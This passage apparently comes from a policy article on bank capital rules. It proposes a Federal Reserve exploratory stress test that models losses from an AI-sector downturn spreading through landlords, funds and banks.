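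Banks and their critics want opposite changes to capital rules. Global Finance reported in June that the bank lobby wants regulators to revise their Basel proposal to reduce its overlap with the stress test. If both rules require capital for the same trading loss, a bank has to hold capital for it twice. The complaint is reasonable, but removing the overlap would also reduce the total capital that protects banks against losses neither rule anticipates.

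Barr wants regulators to keep capital requirements high and supervision strong. Better data on the borrowers behind nonbank loans would also help.

A stress test designed around AI would fill a different gap. The Fed could assume that hyperscalers cut their spending by 40%, data centers and used chips lose most of their value, and interest rates stay high. It could also assume that one large AI lab defaults at the start, then trace the losses through landlords, guarantors and funds to the banks. Critics can ask for such a test each year through the new comment process.

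In 2025, the Fed ran separate exploratory tests of severe stress at nonbank lenders and of the simultaneous failure of five large hedge funds. Those tests didn't affect any bank's capital requirement. An exploratory test of AI-related losses could work the same way, and it would be most useful if the Fed published the results for each bank.
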